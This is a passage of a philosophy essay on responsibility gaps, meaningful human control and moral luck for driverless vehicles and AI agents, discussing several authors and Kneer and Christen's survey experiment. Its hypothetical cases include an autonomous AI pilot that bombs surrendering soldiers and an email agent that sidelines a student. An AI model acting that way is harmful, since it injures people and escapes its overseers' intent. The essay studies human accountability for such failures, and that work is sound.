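Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument works against the gap as they define it, but not obviously against the 2021 paper. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's culpability gap requires only wrongdoing with a good excuse, so they don't have to claim that blame is still fitting. They can say it is a pity that nobody is culpable, because culpability gives people a reason to take care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other conceptions of the gap may be useful. Their argument also concerns only blame, so it doesn't apply to the other three gaps.

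Their positive proposal is more important. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. When an operator has an excuse, it is often because an enabler failed. If a factory's safety officers neglect to install a protective measure and a machine injures a worker, the machine's operators may have an excuse, but the officers are indirectly to blame.

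Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore want to replace responsibility gaps with "control gaps". An agent has a control gap if it is less responsive to moral reasons than it should be, or should at least appear to be, and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. Enablers have a duty to close such gaps, and they can be blameworthy for leaving one open even if no accident follows. Meaningful human control is one of four ways to close them. The others are to make the artificial agent a genuine moral agent, to add safety barriers, and to restrict where and how it operates.

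The simplest remedy for the Uber car would probably have been for Arizona to keep it off public roads until it was safer. Then it would have mattered less whether the operator was paying attention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could agree, since they also count rules and surroundings as part of the system. The two proposals therefore differ less in practice than the argument about incoherence suggests. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that a control gap in an artificial agent always comes from some failure by its enablers, which is doubtful when the danger comes from interactions between parts made by many firms.

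Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, keeps the concept of a responsibility gap but splits it in two. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed. This distinction would have helped the 2021 paper, which treats opacity and many hands as causes of the same culpability gap. Investigators need better records if opacity hides a careless firm, but if no firm had the job of testing the parts together, better records won't help them find a culprit, and somebody has to assign that job.

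### Whose reasons?

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but their reasons often conflict. Uber wanted to develop its technology quickly, Arizona wanted investment, and Herzberg presumably wanted to cross the road safely. The car served the first two aims quite well. If that had been enough for tracking, the car would have been under meaningful human control when it killed her. Applying the tracking condition therefore requires a moral judgment about which people and which reasons are relevant.

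Ordering reasons from near to distant does not determine which should take priority. If a passenger wants to exceed the speed limit, the lawmakers' distant reason should override hers. If she sees a child in the road and tells the car to stop, her near reason should override the company's timetable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim only that tracking helps people identify tensions between values, and Khomkhunsorn says that how to reconcile them remains an open question.

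According to Khomkhunsorn, the people affected are supposed to negotiate a set of values, which designers then turn into requirements. This is a reasonable procedure, but a company has engineers and lawyers to represent it, while a pedestrian usually doesn't know the negotiation is happening. It would help to limit what the other parties may agree to, for example by adding Simpson and Müller's obligation to minimise the risk to each person. Then Uber's wish for faster development could not have outweighed Herzberg's safety, however many people would have benefited.

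### From theory to design

In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci only sketched their proposal and left the details to future work. The fullest attempt to make it usable is Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which brings together five years of work by engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft. They use the scale of near and distant reasons to assess tracking, and an "evaluation cascade table" to assess tracing. Engineers can apply the table to a planned driving system to find where no suitable person is in a position to take responsibility.

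They also consider what drivers would need to learn. In many partly automated cars, the driver has to supervise the system or take over when prompted. Current driving courses hardly teach these skills, so a car could fail the tracing condition because its driver lacked training, even if its software worked as intended.

This is progress, because an engineer can use a table to find a fault before anyone is hurt. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues list running real-world pilots and embedding the method in institutions among the tasks for future research. They have shown that the method can expose weaknesses in a design, but not that cars designed this way leave fewer responsibility gaps when they crash. Driving is also a favourable case, since licensing, traffic law and vehicle standards already define roles for many of the people involved.

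Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to cover more than driving in their 2022 paper on "actionable properties" for AI development. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven were among the co-authors. They propose that a system under meaningful human control should have four properties:

- Its designers have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which it may operate.
- The people and the AI in it have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
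- Each person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They discuss automated vehicles and AI-based hiring as examples. The properties are easier to work with than tracking and tracing, but designers still have to decide which situations are morally significant and how much ability is enough. The third property would have counted against Uber's arrangement, which made one operator answerable for a car whose design and test programme she had no authority to change. Uber had that authority but also a commercial reason to keep testing, so a regulator would probably have had to enforce the property. But Arizona's authorities wanted the company's business.

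## What does the division change about moral luck for designers and operators?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not discuss moral luck, so applying their four forms of responsibility to it is a reconstruction. Suppose two teams in different cities release the same driverless delivery van. Each team includes engineers who prepared the van and operators who supervise it from a control room. The teams run the same tests and take the same care. Nothing goes wrong in one city, but in the other an unusual reflection confuses the van's sensors and the van kills a pedestrian. The teams differ only in luck, so if the unlucky team deserves harsher judgment, it is because of luck.

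### Blame

If nobody could have foreseen the death, neither team is culpable. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count causing an avoidable crash as acting wrongly, even if the people involved have a good excuse. By that standard, only the unlucky team acted wrongly, though it has an excuse. So luck creates a culpability gap in one city and not in the other, although both teams made the same choices.

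Tracing, which requires somebody to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, moves any blame back to the decision to release the van. This helps only when one team was careless and the other wasn't. Suppose both teams knew that reflections might be a problem and skipped the relevant tests to save a week. They made the same bad decision, but only one team's van killed somebody. If blame depends only on the decision, both teams deserve the same blame. Many people would still blame the unlucky team more, as they do when two drivers neglect their brakes and only one hits somebody.

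The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests a way to accommodate both reactions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He distinguishes between how much a person is responsible for and how responsible that person is. The unlucky team is to blame for a reckless release and a death, and the lucky team only for a reckless release, but both are equally blameworthy. Demirtas rejects even this, holding that outcomes never affect what anyone is to blame for. Zimmerman's version seems better for the victims, because the pedestrian's family can say that somebody is to blame for her death without implying that the other team behaved any better.

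Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value culpability partly because it discourages bad behaviour, which is a reason to blame both teams for skipping the tests. But the lucky team will probably escape blame. A death leads to an investigation that uncovers the skipped tests, while nobody has much reason to investigate the team in the other city. Some philosophers who deny moral luck explain everyday judgments in a similar way. They think outcomes don't change what people deserve, but are often the best evidence of what people intended. The two reckless teams differ partly in their luck at getting caught, and a regulator who checked every release beforehand would catch both.

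### Explanations

The death also gives the pedestrian's family a reason to ask the unlucky team why it thought the van was ready, and moral accountability requires the team to answer. If a city agency approved the van, public accountability requires the agency to justify its approval to a forum such as the city council. The agency in the other city approved the same van on the same evidence, but probably nobody there will ask it to justify that decision.

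So luck determines who has to explain themselves. This is less troubling than luck determining who is to blame, because people often acquire duties by luck. Someone who happens to walk past a drowning child ought to help, and nobody thinks worse of him for having been there. Similarly, the unlucky team can owe the family an explanation without having done anything blameworthy. It would be blameworthy if it refused to explain, but it controls whether it refuses.

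Public accountability is a harder case, because the council can also pass judgement and impose consequences. An agency could suffer for bad luck even if its decision was reasonable. It would be fairer if every agency that approved the van had to explain its reasons regularly, whether or not anyone had died.

### Preventing harm

On release day, before anyone knows the outcome, an inspector could judge how well each team has met its active responsibility. Both teams would get the same verdict, and resultant luck would play no part in it.

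Circumstantial and constitutive luck remain. Suppose instead that the teams have different employers. One firm praises engineers who delay an unsafe release, and the other cuts their bonuses. Engineers at the second firm are unlucky in where they work, and after some years they may also be unlucky in their characters, because they have lost the habit of speaking up. The manager who learned that social harms were not her concern and the soldiers who never learned to resist pressure had the same kinds of bad luck. If the control principle also covers these kinds of luck, it is unfair to judge such people more harshly than those with better training.

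Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to change the training and the culture, and they say little about how harshly to judge people whose training or culture was bad. This seems sensible, because a person's bad luck often results from someone else's decision. For example, executives choose the bonus scheme that engineers work under. We could go on to ask who shaped the executives, until, as Nagel feared, nobody is left to judge, but a firm can change its bonuses without answering that question.

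### Goetze on moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that often nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its designers must take responsibility anyway. Goetze starts from ordinary cases in which people answer for behaviour that isn't their own. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The child's parents should apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would have failed to understand part of what being a parent involves.

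Goetze explains this through "moral entanglement", which occurs when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents are entangled with their child because they helped make him who he is. Williams's lorry driver is entangled with his own past self because he can't help wondering what he might have done differently. Designers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is finished. They are also usually in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. So after a death they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and change the system.

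On this account, both van teams are entangled with their vans, but only the unlucky team has a death to make amends for. Goetze also thinks designers may take some credit for the good their systems do, as the owner of a heroic dog might. The lucky team can therefore take some credit for a safe van, even though it was no more careful than the unlucky one.

Goetze intends this as an alternative to rules that lawmakers or professional bodies impose, such as strict liability, because those rules determine who must pay or answer without explaining why that person is morally responsible. But Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, and that strong entanglements create obligations while weak ones only give reasons. It seems to follow that an engineer who lives for her work owes the pedestrian's family more than a colleague who does it for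 the money. This is hard to accept, and it makes the duty depend on constitutive luck. The argument from the designers' professional position avoids the problem, because that position is the same however much they care about their work.

### Kiener on abundance

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also starts from the lorry driver, but argues that he is already responsible and doesn't have to make himself so. The responsibility in question is "strict moral answerability", a duty to answer for a harm even without fault. According to Kiener, a person has it if:

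1. that person caused the harm or contributed to it, and
2. that person had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The driver meets both conditions, since everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He owes the child's parents an answer, which may be short. He could tell them that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

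Kiener's argument for this draws on Gardner, who held that reasons persist when people fail to do what they had reason to do. A parent who can't take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, because the driver had reasons to avoid hitting anyone, he should do the next best thing now that he has hit a child. Shrugging off the death as bad luck would be disrespectful. Kiener claims only that this best explains such cases. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the careful driver has no bad judgment to reconsider.

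With AI, a great many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the reduced grip coincide. Carol and Dan are each fully answerable, because sharing responsibility with more people does not reduce anyone's share. Testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed are fully answerable too. Kiener concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

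When many people are answerable, nobody can realistically demand answers from all of them, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people could volunteer to answer, which would give others permission to hold them answerable. It might also be appropriate to start with those who contributed most, although philosophers disagree about how to measure contributions.

Answerability of this kind depends heavily on resultant luck, since only the unlucky van team has it. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make a car speed up and crash, but if they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because his mistake took effect before Carol's could. If answerability is only a duty, like the duty to help a drowning child, its dependence on luck doesn't conflict with the control principle. But Kiener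 calls it genuine moral responsibility, and the more it resembles a judgment of the person, the harder it is to accept that only Dan deserves it.

Kiener expects critics to say that a gap in blame remains, and replies that a gap exists only where something needed is missing. Nobody complains, for example, of a gap in responsibility for the movements of the planets. If society had a fair way of holding people answerable, it might not need blame as well, except where the answers revealed a fault. This argument is fairly convincing for the careful van teams, but less so as a case for replacing blame in general. A short answer may be enough from a careful driver, but companies that expected to give nothing more would have little reason to be careful.

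### Can people owe an answer they cannot give?

Kiener points out that answerability is "not identical to explainability", so people may have to answer for a system they can't explain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this to a researcher who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. If the agent's decisions cut a student off from supervision, the student is entitled to an answer even if the researcher can't reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests.

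If so, Kiener's abundance is compatible with a gap in moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci said that opaque systems make people less able to explain, not that nobody has a duty to. A hundred people may owe the pedestrian's family an answer even though none of them can say why the van didn't stop.

Kiener could reply that they can all give some kind of answer, by describing their precautions, giving their reasons for releasing the van, and apologising. If that is all the family wants, there is no gap. But if the family wants to know why the van didn't stop, having more people to ask won't help. The patient whose doctor relies on an opaque diagnostic system is in the same position. So Kiener has a good case that somebody owes an answer, but not that anybody can give a satisfactory one.

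### Luck with AI agents

Baum and colleagues also extend meaningful human control to AI agents, and they discuss moral luck directly. The researcher's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved each reply, but if she only reviewed broad patterns afterwards, she could miss what matters to her until the harm was done. For instance, each refusal of a meeting might be reasonable, but most of a week's refusals might go to students because they tend to ask at short notice.

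Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it should hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This is a way to make the agent track her more distant reasons, such as her commitment to teaching.

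With the agenda, the researcher's luck lies in whether it covers the considerations that turn out to matter, rather than in what the agent happens to do in a particular case. Two researchers could write the same reasonable agenda, but only one might have a student who needs help at short notice.

One might object that this turns bad luck into fault, because people will call an agenda inadequate if it failed to cover the student. Baum and colleagues reply that the researcher has to answer for her agent's conduct however things turn out, but that luck affects the kind of answer she can give. She may be able to justify the agenda, or admit that it had a gap but show that nobody could have expected her to see it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some constitutive luck with it.

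This is why they say that their framework redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. It is an improvement, because a person has more control over an agenda than over thousands of separate actions. But someone still has to decide after the harm whether the gap in the agenda was excusable, and by then a missing line about students will look much more obvious. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, which leaves out cases where several people share the supervision. Those cases would include both van teams.

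### Whom do people blame?

Danaher's worry about scapegoats is partly a prediction about how people will react, which Kneer and Christen tested in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). Their 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) read a story based on Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions of the story and an AI that could make its own decisions in the other half. Each participant read only one version and rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

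- **The pilot:** Participants rated the human pilot as more responsible than the AI. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, though not significantly so in Japan.
- **The general:** Participants rated him as more responsible if he had sent the AI. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. Americans and Germans put him clearly above the midpoint only in the AI version, and the Japanese did so in both.
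- **The two together:** The average rating for pilot and general was about the same in both versions. The 2023 draft by Kneer and Christen puts the difference at 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant.

People assigned about as much responsibility when the pilot was an AI as when it was a human, but they divided it differently. Kneer and Christen infer that people wrongly blame machines, and that armies or companies could exploit this to escape blame. The ratings of the AI support this worry. Kneer and Christen also say that people partly excuse the humans who work with AI. But people held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot. They rated him less responsible only in comparison with the human pilot.

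Whether participants made the general a scapegoat depends on whether he could have foreseen the bombing. If he couldn't, they treated him unfairly, as people would if they blamed the careful van team. If he should have known that the AI might do this, their ratings may be about right. The question was also ambiguous in the way Santoni de Sio and Mecacci complained about, because someone who calls the general "morally responsible" may think he deserves punishment, or only that he owes an explanation.

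The soldiers die in every version of the story, so the experiment doesn't test outcome luck. Kneer and Christen leave the effect of outcome severity to future research. Kneer had already studied outcome luck with Edouard Machery, in experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Participants who compared two cases that differed only in the outcome tended to judge the people in both equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one case blamed the person more when the outcome was more harmful, almost entirely because they assumed that the person had been more negligent.

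If the same is true of AI, people in the unlucky city will probably decide that their team was careless, because they see only the van that killed someone. An inquiry could correct this by also examining the other team's release.
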